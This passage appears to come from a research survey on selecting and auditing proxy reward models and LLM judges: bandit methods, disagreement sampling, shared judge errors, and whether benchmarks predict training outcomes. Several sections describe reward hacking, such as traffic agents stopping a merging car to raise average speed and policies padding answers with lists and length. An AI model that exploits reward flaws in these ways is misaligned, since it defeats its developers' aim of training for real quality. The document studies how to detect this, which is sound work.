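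A successor, *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026), lets the policies keep learning during the live trials, so the developer must divide the trials between finding the best policy and improving it. After each round of training, the method fits a straight line to a policy's last few scores and predicts its score a few rounds ahead. It then trains the policy whose forecast is closest to the best score so far, relative to the forecast's uncertainty. If the best score is 80, a policy with a forecast of 70 and an uncertainty of 5 would have to exceed its forecast by twice its uncertainty to reach it. A policy with a forecast of 60 and an uncertainty of 20 would have to exceed its forecast by only its uncertainty, so it gets the next round.

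Bozkurt and colleagues tested this with 16 candidate policies on 23 datasets for simulated robots and mazes. A score of 100% meant matching the best policy obtainable with every outcome known in advance. The active method averaged 82.3%, compared with 64.3% for training one randomly chosen policy and 63.1% for training all 16 equally. Keeping the best policy from offline training scored 28.6%.

Early behaviour was sometimes a poor guide to later results. In one maze, even the best of the original policies did slightly worse on average than moving at random, but the active method reached 98.6%. The method did worst on two tasks, a swimming robot and a four-legged one, where the policies showed no progress for a long time. Because nothing distinguished the candidates, it could spend the whole budget looking for one that improved. Proxies whose effects appear only late in training would be hard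 to distinguish for the same reason, and one whose harmful effects appear late would look fine at first.

### Choosing a reward model for each batch of prompts

The experiments above concern agents in games and robotics. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) uses a bandit to choose among reward models for language models. It picks a reward model for each batch of 16 prompts rather than one for the whole training run, on the view that a reward model suited to mathematics may be poor at judging stories.

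For each prompt, the language model in training writes 30 answers. The chosen reward model scores them, and LASeR forms ten pairs of a better and a worse answer. The language model then trains on these pairs. The bandit rule, LinUCB, describes each batch by a list of numbers c, which is the average of the language model's internal representations of the prompts. For each reward model k it computes

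score = c·θ + α√(cᵀA⁻¹c)

The first term predicts how useful the reward model will be on this kind of batch, using weights θ learned from earlier batches. The second is an uncertainty bonus, which is large when the rule has rarely used the reward model on similar prompts. The constant α scales the bonus. After training on the batch, the rule adds ccᵀ to the matrix A and adds the result times c to a running total b. The weights θ are A⁻¹b.

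In a simple case, c is always the single number 1, A starts at 1, b starts at 0 and α is 1. A reward model used eight times with results that add up to 5.4 then has A = 9, so its score is 5.4/9 + 1/√9 = 0.93. Another, used three times with results that add up to 2, has A = 4 and a score of 2/4 + 1/√4 = 1.00. The rule picks the second reward model, even though its predicted result is lower, because it has been used less.

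Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters each. They measured accuracy on three tests with answer keys, covering common-sense questions, school mathematics and general knowledge.

| How the training run used the reward models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One reward model, ranked highest on a public leaderboard | 74.87% |
| One reward model, the best in hindsight | 75.13% |
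| A classifier trained on labelled preferences to pick the reward model | 74.60% |
| The average score of all four | 73.65% |
| Only the pairs on which the four agreed most | 75.41% |
| LASeR | 76.32% |

LASeR scored 1.45 points higher than the single reward model ranked highest on the leaderboard and 2.67 points higher than averaging the four scores. It scored 1.19 points higher than the reward model that turned out best and 0.91 points higher than the ensemble based on agreement. Across five runs, the standard deviation was below 0.3 points on each test. LASeR also took about half as long to train as averaging the scores, because it runs only one reward model per batch.

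GPT-4o, rather than human judges, compared how the trained models answered everyday requests from chatbot users. It chose the answers of the model trained with LASeR over those of the model trained with the leaderboard's top reward model 56% of the time, and over those of the model trained on averaged scores 73% of the time.

### What LASeR's bandit learns from

LinUCB learns from the language model's training loss, with its sign reversed and its value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, rather than from human labels or test scores. The loss is low when the language model has learned to clearly favour the answers that the reward model picked. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a reward model with informative, consistent rankings will produce a low loss and therefore be used more often.

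The same reasoning suggests that LASeR could favour a proxy because it is predictable, even if it is wrong. A reward model that always prefers the longer answer is consistent, and length is easy to learn, so the loss on its pairs should fall quickly. A better reward model that can tell sound arguments from unsound ones may produce pairs that are harder to learn from, so LASeR may give it less credit. This is an inference from how the signal works, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report a case of it. They do warn that the bandit might wrongly favour a reward model built on the same model that writes the answers.

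LASeR reports several results that support its method. In one, replacing the training loss with a signal based on the answer key lowered average accuracy to 73.9%. That signal was the correctness of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. It is zero whenever both answers are right or both are wrong, which may explain part of the difference.

The bandit's choices also matched the known strengths of the four reward models. One, based on Qwen1.5, was good at reasoning but scored nearly 40 points below two of the others on a chat benchmark. LASeR used it for about half of the mathematics prompts and much less for creative writing. In another test, the bandit trained on everyday requests chose a reward model to judge each pair in RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known preferences. This gave more correct judgments than using any single reward model.

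LASeR also lost little accuracy when some scores were unreliable. Adding random noise to the reward models' scores reduced its accuracy by 0.55 points, compared with 1.6 points for a method that used the models in a fixed order. In another experiment, LASeR chose among automatic measures of reasoning quality. When Nguyen and colleagues added measures that agree poorly with human ratings, its accuracy fell by only 0.13 points on average. This experiment comes closest to testing consistent but wrong proxies, although a measure unrelated to quality is less dangerous than one that reliably rewards the wrong thing.

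Nguyen and colleagues state that LASeR can succeed only if, for every prompt, at least one of the reward models agrees with human judgment more often than chance. They point out that any method that trains on reward models has the same requirement. But LASeR must also find that reward model, and the training loss doesn't show whether people would agree with a given reward model.

*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* provides some outside evidence. Its method first learns from existing preference data which reward models do well on which kinds of prompt. During training, it chooses a reward model by Thompson sampling, which draws a value for each model from a current probability distribution over how well that model does and picks the model with the highest draw. The method did better than single reward models, ensembles and other ways of switching between reward models.

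A developer could instead get the bandit's signal by asking a person to judge one of the language model's answers after each batch. On the school mathematics data, LASeR trains on 6,750 problems ten times over, in batches of 16, so this would take about 4,200 judgments. Each judgment would test only the reward model used for that batch, but it would do so on an answer that training had just produced.

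## Whether disagreement between proxies shows where they fail

When two proxies prefer different answers to a prompt, one of them is wrong, provided that one answer is better. A developer can find such pairs of answers without any human labels. If these pairs include the ones where proxies make their worst mistakes, labeling a small number of them could help a lot in choosing which proxy to trust.

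### The maximum discrepancy competition

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, built a contest between image classifiers on this idea. It looks for the images most likely to prove one of two classifiers wrong, in four steps:

1. Run every classifier on a large pool of unlabelled images.
2. For each pair of classifiers, keep the k images on which their answers are furthest apart.
3. Ask people whether each of these images contains the object that each classifier named.
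4. Divide one classifier's accuracy on those images by the other's, and combine the ratios from all pairs into a single ranking.

The distance between two answers comes from WordNet, a tree of concepts in which two breeds of dog are close together and a dog and a watermelon are far apart. Both classifiers must also be at least 80% confident in their answers, so the contest focuses on confident mistakes.

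The number of labels doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so a developer can search a huge pool for rare but extreme disagreements without collecting more labels.

Wang and colleagues compared eleven classifiers using a pool of 168,000 photos, from which they selected 30 for each pair of classifiers (k = 30). Five graduate students labelled the 1,650 selected photos. Exactly one classifier in the pair was right on 53.5% of them, both were right on 32.9% (a photo can show two objects) and neither was right on 13.6%. The final ranking correlated at 0.89 with the ranking by accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test, and was fairly stable once k exceeded 15.

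The two rankings differed somewhat. VGG16BN and ResNet34 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (73.4% and 73.3%), but VGG16BN ranked two places higher in the contest. It also ranked above ResNet101, which scores 77.4% on ImageNet. We can't tell from this trial which ranking better predicts accuracy on ordinary photos, because the contest uses only extreme cases.

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* applies the design to reward models. It suits choices between two answers because when two proxies prefer different answers, a clear label shows that exactly one of them is wrong. One natural measure of distance is the gap between the probabilities that the proxies assign to the same answer being better. If A gives the first answer a 95% chance of being better and B gives it 10%, the gap is 85 percentage points. With ten reward models and k set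 to 30, the contest would need up to 1,350 labels.

Wang and colleagues point out that the contest compares models without measuring how good any of them is, and that it assumes all of them are reasonably good. It also skips every mistake that two models share. VGG16BN and ResNet34 give the same wrong answer on 3,149 of the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photos, so a contest between them would never select those images.

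### Disagreement as a guide to training

Researchers have also used disagreement to decide which labels to collect for training a reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this with an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. Gleave and Irving (2022) report in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that this method reduced the labels needed in about three quarters of the simulated robotics and Atari tasks.

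Gleave and Irving tried the same approach with language. Each member of their ensemble started as a copy of one pre-trained language model with 417 million parameters. Members differed only in a randomly initialised final layer and in which random half of the data they learned from. The pool held 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For each label, the method drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one of them by one of three rules:

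- the comparison the model was least sure about
- the one for which a randomly chosen member predicted the highest reward
- the one on which the members' predictions varied most

After 4,096 labels, none of the three rules did significantly better than random selection.

Gleave and Irving suggest that the first rule failed because of noise. A model's prediction for a pair may be uncertain because people are split on it, and labeling that pair then improves the model little. Variation between ensemble members should separate this noise from uncertainty that more data would reduce. To test this, they trained a reward model on all the data and treated its predictions as the truth. The correlation between an ensemble's variation and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so the variation explained at most 13% of the differences in error. They suspect that the members were too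 alike because they all came from one pre-trained model.

The task may also have left little room for any rule to succeed. Even when trained on the full training set, a reward model of this size agreed with people on only about 62% of test pairs.

The strongest rules in the 2025 comparison by Shen, Sun and Ton also required the two answers to differ widely in the model's internal representation, which Gleave and Irving's rules did not. This requirement probably helps by excluding pairs of nearly identical answers, which leave both models and people unsure. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* measures success by best-of-8 on new prompts, while Gleave and Irving's earlier work measured accuracy on existing comparisons.

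A pilot by Afrin and Shihab (2026), reported in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, was inconclusive. They trained one copy of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on prompts where several reward models disagreed and another on random prompts. A separate reward model scored both copies. Over three repeats, the copy trained on disputed prompts scored 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 higher. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to matter. No people took part, and the training labels came from the average score of the same reward models that disagreed. Selecting disputed prompts therefore added no outside information that could correct those models.

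These experiments concern training. For choosing between fixed proxies, labeling the pairs they disagree on is still the efficient way to use human judgments, whatever caused the disagreement. However, those labels don't show whether the proxies are right on the pairs where they agree.

### Errors that disagreement can't reveal

Afrin and Shihab divide the error of each judge, meaning a reward model or LLM judge, into two parts. One part is common to all the judges and the other is the judge's own:

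score = true quality + shared error + own error

They measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. If there are J judges, and the own errors are equally large and independent of each other and of the shared error, then

variance of the error in the mean score = Var(shared) + Var(own)/J

average disagreement = Var(own) × (J − 1)/J

Averaging the judges' scores cancels much of their individual errors but does not reduce the error they share. Their disagreement depends only on the individual errors, because subtracting the mean removes anything the judges have in common.

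Two panels of two judges can therefore be equally unreliable and look very different:

| | Var(shared) | Var(own) | Disagreement | Error variance, two judges | Error variance, ten such judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar judges | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| Dissimilar judges | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.30 |

Judges on the second panel disagree with each other ten times as much as those on the first, but the panel's mean score is no worse. The second panel is also the only one that extra judges would improve much.

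A developer might hope to work out the shared error by analysing the scores more cleverly. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without outside evidence or further assumptions. Suppose two judges score a short answer and a long one as follows:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7 |
| Long answer | 8.2 | 7.8 | 8 |

One explanation for these scores is that the short answer's true quality is 7, the long answer's is 8, and each judge is off by 0.2. Another is that the true qualities are 7 and 5, and both judges add three points to the long answer for its length. Both explanations produce the same scores, but the long answer is better under the first and worse under the second. A reliable human label on this pair would distinguish between the two explanations.

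The general proof works in the same way. Given any explanation of a set of scores, we can raise the true quality of each answer by some amount h, which can differ from answer to answer, and lower every judge's error on that answer by the same h. The scores stay the same, as does anything a developer could calculate from them, including the disagreement, but the shared error changes by h. Since h can take almost any values, the shared error can't be determined from the scores. (Afrin and Shihab require h to average zero over the answers to a prompt, which doesn't weaken the result, because adding a constant to the quality of every answer doesn't affect their order.) Xu and colleagues' finding that one can't infer a judge's bias towards elaborate answers from its choices has the same structure.

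Shared error matters more when a developer optimises against the mean score. For errors whose extremes are no more common than a normal distribution allows, Afrin and Shihab show that best-of-K loses on average at most

2√(2v ln K)

in quality compared with the best of the K answers. Here v is the variance of the error in the mean score or, if the errors are not exactly normal, a somewhat larger number that bounds their spread. In the table above, going from two judges to ten would lower this limit by 48% for the dissimilar judges but only 4% for the similar ones. The limit is cautious. In 120 simulated settings, the actual loss never exceeded 12% of it.

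### An audit with five reward models

Afrin and Shihab then tested five real reward models from three families on school mathematics problems. A very small language model generated 32 answers to each problem, and they used an answer key as the gold reward. They compared all 31 possible panels of these reward models and six ways of combining the scores.

Selecting answers by the mean score of all five reward models gave a correct answer on 10% of the 120 test problems, although 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32 candidates. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better or worse at selecting correct answers. Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced how far the scores overstated the quality of the selected answers. The model that wrote the answers got only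 3% of them right, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

They also tried to certify an upper limit on the loss from trusting the combined score. The certificate requires two outside measures of quality, called anchors, because noise in a single anchor would look like an error that all the judges share. If the two anchors' errors are unrelated, multiplying the two sets of measurements cancels this noise on average. For the mathematics problems, they used the answer key and a separate reward model as anchors.

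The certificate used 80 problems with two answers each. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was

4 × √(ln 40 / (2 × 80)) ≈ 0.61

This allowance is about 36 times the estimate. In all 855 settings, the certified limit equalled the largest loss possible on the scale, so the certificate was valid but gave no information. Afrin and Shihab calculate that shrinking the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs of answers. A bound based on the observed spread of the data would probably need only thousands, but that is still far more than a small budget of human labels allows.

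Suitable anchors are also hard to find without an answer key. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. Their scores correlated at 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the models tended to rank answers to the open-ended prompts in opposite orders.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

Earlier work had found shared errors in more varied ensembles. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pre-trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each language model. This addressed Gleave and Irving's concern that reward models made from one pre-trained model are too alike. Two reward models from different pre-trained models picked different best-of-16 answers more than half the time.

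Varying the pre-training helped. With the largest of these models, best-of-n on Reddit summaries beat the original model's output 90% of the time using an ensemble with varied pre-training, compared with 87.3% when only the later training varied and 85.3% with a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it could share the errors of the reward models being tested.

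Policies still exploited faults shared by every reward model in the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning and identified five habits that the ensemble failed to prevent. About half the answers from policies trained for helpfulness were lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves a policy's outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

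Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts a number on this overlap. If the errors of two judges have an average correlation φ, then k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Kohli tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the gold standard was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 2.6.

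The average correlation between judges' errors was only slightly lower for models from different companies (0.39) than for models from the same company (0.44). The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

The result closest to reward modelling comes from RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two answers. The nine judges together were worth 2.0 independent votes. Their majority was right on 92.7% of pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%. In Kohli's simulation of judges with the same error rates but independent errors, the majority was right on 99.5%.

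Disagreement still helped locate errors in Kohli's main test. Of 1,000 items, the judges were unanimous on 319 and wrong on 9.1% of those. Their majority was wrong on 37% of the other 681. A developer who labelled only the disputed items would have found errors four times as often as among the unanimous ones, but would have missed about 29 of the panel's 280 mistakes. If the judges had erred independently, they would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous items.

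### When people disagree too

Disputed pairs can also be a poor use of human judgments because people may be as divided as the proxies. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair. People preferred different answers on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, even after Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference.

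Most of these disagreements were matters of taste or interpretation. The amount of detail contributed to about 40% of the cases examined by hand, and formatting to 20% to 32%. In about a fifth, the prompt was unclear and the two answers were based on different interpretations of it. Errors in an answer contributed to only 14% to 24%.

A proxy's own scores don't identify the pairs of answers on which people are split. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two answers' scores indicates such a split. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, standard reward models got between 0.40 and 0.49. Models trained to predict a range of human ratings for each answer did better, and the ones Zhang and colleagues designed got between 0.58 and 0.65.

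Disagreement between models is somewhat more informative. In Kohli's test, how divided the judges were on an item correlated at 0.30 with how divided people were. Disagreement sampling would therefore tend to pick contested items more often than random sampling. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

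Contested pairs can use up a label budget quickly. The 67 labels that separate proxies A and B in the running example are enough only if each label matches the majority view. If each labeller sides with the majority only 60% of the time, A's share of the disputes falls from 65% to

0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 53%

and the same bound asks for 1,664 labels.

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rating single answers. Its method chooses among a language model's answers when users' tastes vary, penalising answers that divide people. The main uncertainty in an answer's average rating is proportional to the spread of its ratings divided by the square root of their number. An answer with three times the spread therefore needs nine times as many ratings for the same precision.

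Answers rarely have several human ratings each, so DARC can estimate human disagreement from how much a reward model's scores vary under small perturbations. Zou and colleagues don't claim that their guarantees for human ratings fully carry over to this estimate. The guarantees weaken as the estimate departs from the disagreement among human raters.

A developer could drop contested pairs, since neither proxy is clearly wrong when people are evenly split, but this would remove some important cases. In one of the two collections, 16% of the splits that Zhang and colleagues examined involved safety, such as whether to answer a question about physically disciplining a pet. It may be better to write a policy on such questions first and ask labellers to apply it.

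### Conflicts between a proxy and the policy

Another approach compares a proxy with the language model that it will train. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, send people the prompts on which the two conflict most. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the method records the proxy's score for each answer and the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to it. It then expresses both numbers in standard deviations from their average for that prompt. The conflict score is the distance between them:

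conflict = |standardised proxy score − standardised log-probability|

If the proxy scores an answer 1.5 standard deviations above average and the policy scores it 0.5 below, the answer's conflict score is 2. A prompt qualifies for labeling if its average conflict exceeds a threshold and the proxy and the policy rank its answers in sufficiently different orders. When too many prompts qualify, those with the most conflict are labeled first. The proxy is retrained on the new labels and then used to train the policy.

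The strictest threshold in the main safety experiment was 1.6. An average can be that high only if the correlation between the proxy's scores and the policy's log-probabilities is −0.28 or lower, so the method selects prompts where the proxy would largely reverse the policy's preferences.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on safety and helpfulness. For safety, they gave the policy and the proxy different gaps in their knowledge. The policy's training data covered seven of 19 categories of harm, and the proxy's covered eight, with one category in common. A stronger reward model or GPT-4o supplied the labels in place of people, and there was no limit on their number. A gold reward model then scored the results:

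| Labels used to retrain the proxy | Safety (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random, from a reward model | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| High-conflict, from a reward model | −2.90 | 3.36 |
| Random, from GPT-4o | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| High-conflict, from GPT-4o | −3.53 | 3.31 |

The figures are for the strictest threshold in each experiment. High-conflict labels did better than an equal number of random ones in every comparison, including those at looser thresholds. But the random group's results also improved as the threshold became stricter, which is hard to explain because a stricter threshold gave both groups fewer labels. The random group's safety score went from 2.27 at the loosest threshold to −0.64 at the strictest. Something other than the choice of labels must have affected these results, and the main comparison gives only one figure per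 setting, with no range across repeated runs.

The method can miss errors that a strong policy and the proxy share, because it assumes that their agreement is low-risk. In the safety experiment, neither model's training covered five of the 19 categories of harm. If the policy readily gave a harmful answer in one of these categories and the proxy scored it highly, the two would not conflict, so the method would not flag the answer.

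Comparing a proxy with the policy can still expose some errors that all the proxies share. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its words, so longer answers usually have lower values. If every candidate proxy favoured length, they would agree with each other but conflict with the policy on many prompts. The method would then send those prompts to people, along with others where the longer answer really was better. Liu and colleagues didn't test this use, since their experiments retrain one proxy instead of choosing between several.

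### Reserving labels for pairs on which all proxies agree

The most direct remedy for errors that proxies share is to label some of the pairs on which they agree, which disagreement sampling would skip. In the running example, proxy A is wrong on 28% of all pairs. It disagrees with B on 10% of pairs and is wrong on 35% of those, which accounts for only 3.5 of the 28 points, and B makes the same mistakes on the other 24.5. Labeling only the disputed pairs can show that A is better than B, but it would miss seven eighths of A's mistakes.

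In this example, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of choosing the worse proxy to 1.1% when all 100 labels go to disputed pairs. Moving 20 of them to agreed pairs raises that limit by only 1.6 percentage points, to 2.7%.

The chance of finding a shared error with 20 labels depends on how common such errors are. At the 9.1% rate that Kohli found on unanimous items, there is an 85% chance that the labels include at least one. If the proxies share an error on one agreed pair in a thousand, the chance is only 2%, and raising it to 95% would take about 3,000 labels. Finding no errors in 20 labels is also weak evidence that shared errors are rare, because that result is consistent with a rate of up to 14%.

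Careless labels can look like errors that the proxies share. If people mislabel one pair in ten, about two of 20 labels will contradict the proxies even when the proxies are always right. The developer can ask two more people about each contradicted pair, which takes only a few extra labels. If both agree with the proxies, the first label was probably a mistake, but if all three people reject the proxies' choice, a shared error is much more likely.

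A small reserve can therefore test reasonably well for common shared errors, but not for rare ones. No study described here measures how best to divide a labeling budget between disputed and agreed pairs. The developer could improve the odds of finding shared errors by choosing agreed pairs whose answers differ in a suspicious feature, such as length or the use of lists. Eisenstein and colleagues found such features without human labels by counting them in the outputs of trained policies. They could do so only after training, and answers collected before training may contain few examples of the patterns that training will produce.

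## Whether checks made before training predict which proxy fails

Human labels on a fixed set of existing answers measure how often a proxy agrees with people, but developers collect them mainly to predict how a policy will behave after training on that proxy. Several research groups have tested such predictions by scoring candidate proxies, training a policy on each, and comparing the proxies' scores with the policies' results. Almost all of these groups used formulas, answer keys or another model as the gold reward, so people judged few of the trained policies.

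### Correlation early in training

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. The gold reward in each task was a formula. They trained agents of increasing size on the proxies. With five of the nine, larger agents earned more proxy reward and less gold reward, and in four of those five cases the change was sudden.

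In one traffic task, people wanted short journeys but the proxy measured average speed. Small agents let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents kept the car stopped on the ramp. For example, suppose 20 highway cars drive at 20 metres per second and a merging car drives at 15, for an average of 19.8. If the merging car stops and the others speed up to 22, the average rises to 21.0, even though one car never arrives.

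A developer could have foreseen this problem because the proxy and the gold reward were negatively correlated. In other cases, the correlation didn't reveal the problem. Pan and colleagues measured how the two rewards correlated across 30 runs of the agents at two points, before 1% of training was complete and when the proxy reward was highest. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive at both points, though lower at the second, yet agents still hacked the reward, meaning they earned proxy reward by exploiting its flaws. The proxies with the very highest correlations didn't lead to hacking, so the measure has some value, but a good correlation didn't rule out hacking.

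Correlation measured early can mislead because it depends on what the policy currently does. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus an independent error. Across a set of outputs, the correlation between the two is then

√( Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)) )

An untrained policy produces both good and terrible outputs, so the gold reward varies a lot. If its variance is 4 and the variance of the proxy's error is 1, the correlation between the proxy and the gold reward is 0.89. Training removes the terrible outputs. If the gold reward's variance falls to 0.25 as a result, the correlation drops to 0.45, even though the proxy hasn't changed.

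A sample of 30 runs can also miss rare behaviour that training will later amplify. Measuring the correlation again after training doesn't fully solve the problem, because a loss that affects every run equally leaves the correlation unchanged. If the trained policy's runs are all five points worse than before, the correlation can still be the same as for the original policy.

### Benchmarks predict best-of-n better than reinforcement learning

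*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for language models. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

The first experiment measured how well the benchmark predicts best-of-n performance. A language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its selected answers was 0.87. Most of the seven tests have answer keys, so this result mainly concerns correctness, not human preference.

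They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The original model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced weaker policies. All the reasonably good ones, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, produced policies about as good as the version trained directly on preference data, so a higher score within that range made little difference.

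Some reward models with top benchmark scores but a different base model from the policy's often failed to improve the policy at all, for example when the reward model started from Llama Instruct and the policy from Tulu. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did much worse. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks. They call good accuracy "a prerequisite" for training but not sufficient, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

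The difference between the two uses makes sense because best-of-16 selects from answers the policy already writes, which is close to what the benchmark tests, while reinforcement learning changes the answers. The experiment may understate the risk of training, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs. If a policy improved and then got worse through overoptimisation, the later decline would not lower its score.

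Other evidence points the same way:

- Frick and colleagues, whose trained policies faced real human voters, found that among top reward models a higher score on the original RewardBench went with a worse policy.
- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that higher RewardBench scores didn't necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, an automatically judged chat test. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable and gave better results.
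- *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared learned rewards on 12 simulated control tasks. Some predicted preferences much better than others, yet the resulting policies performed similarly.

The last result shows that a poor test score doesn't always mean a poor policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate better with both best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. Matching the test to the intended use may therefore help.

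### Agreement across prompts and choices within a prompt

Even for best-of-n, the usual summary of agreement can be misleading. Developers often report the correlation between a judge's scores and reference scores over all prompts and answers together. This can be high just because the judge recognises which prompts get good answers, as in this small example:

| | Reference score | Judge's score |
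|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, answer 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy prompt, answer 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard prompt, answer 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard prompt, answer 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The correlation over all four rows is 0.95, but the judge scores the worse answer higher on both prompts. Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so with this judge it would do worse than choosing at random.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested an LLM judge on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Picking the answer with the highest GPT-5 score achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice, and found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared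 with 25% by chance.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. This fix isn't reliable, though, because in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed computing budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

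In a further test, all five judges had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. GPT-5.2's correlation was 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and it achieved 69% of the possible improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts, and it achieved 24%. The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg didn't collect new human judgments or train any policies.

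Human labels that compare two answers to the same prompt avoid the problem in the table, but easy pairs can still make a proxy look better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the test, the judge's agreement with the reference on which answer was better rose from 68% to 88%, even though its ability to choose between good answers had not changed. Labelling only the pairs on which candidate proxies disagree should exclude many easy pairs, because most candidates will get them right.

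### Two judges with nearly equal scores

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of test scores failing to predict training results. It compares two LLM judges that write out their reasons before choosing an answer, the general-purpose model Qwen3-14B and the specialised judge RRM-32B. Each judge supplied the reward for training a separate copy of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, under the same conditions.

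The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B improved its average over eight tests from 53.9 to 59.1. The whole gain came from three tests of general conversation, while its scores on the mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following tests fell by between 0.3 and 3.5 points. The average of the copy trained with RRM-32B got much worse, although the two judges had nearly the same accuracy on three preference benchmarks:

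| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct choices with unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Correct choices with unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The last two columns suggest an explanation. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but its written explanation cites the sympathetic answer's bullet points. A policy trained on such a judge could earn more reward by adding bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

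To measure this, Lai and colleagues used another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, as a checker. It wrote a reference explanation for each human or benchmark label, or combined human reviewers' comments where they existed. It then identified the facts that decided the comparison and checked whether the judge's explanation mentioned them. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which the judge chose correctly and gave the right reason. Lai and colleagues also compared the checker's verdicts with those of human annotators.

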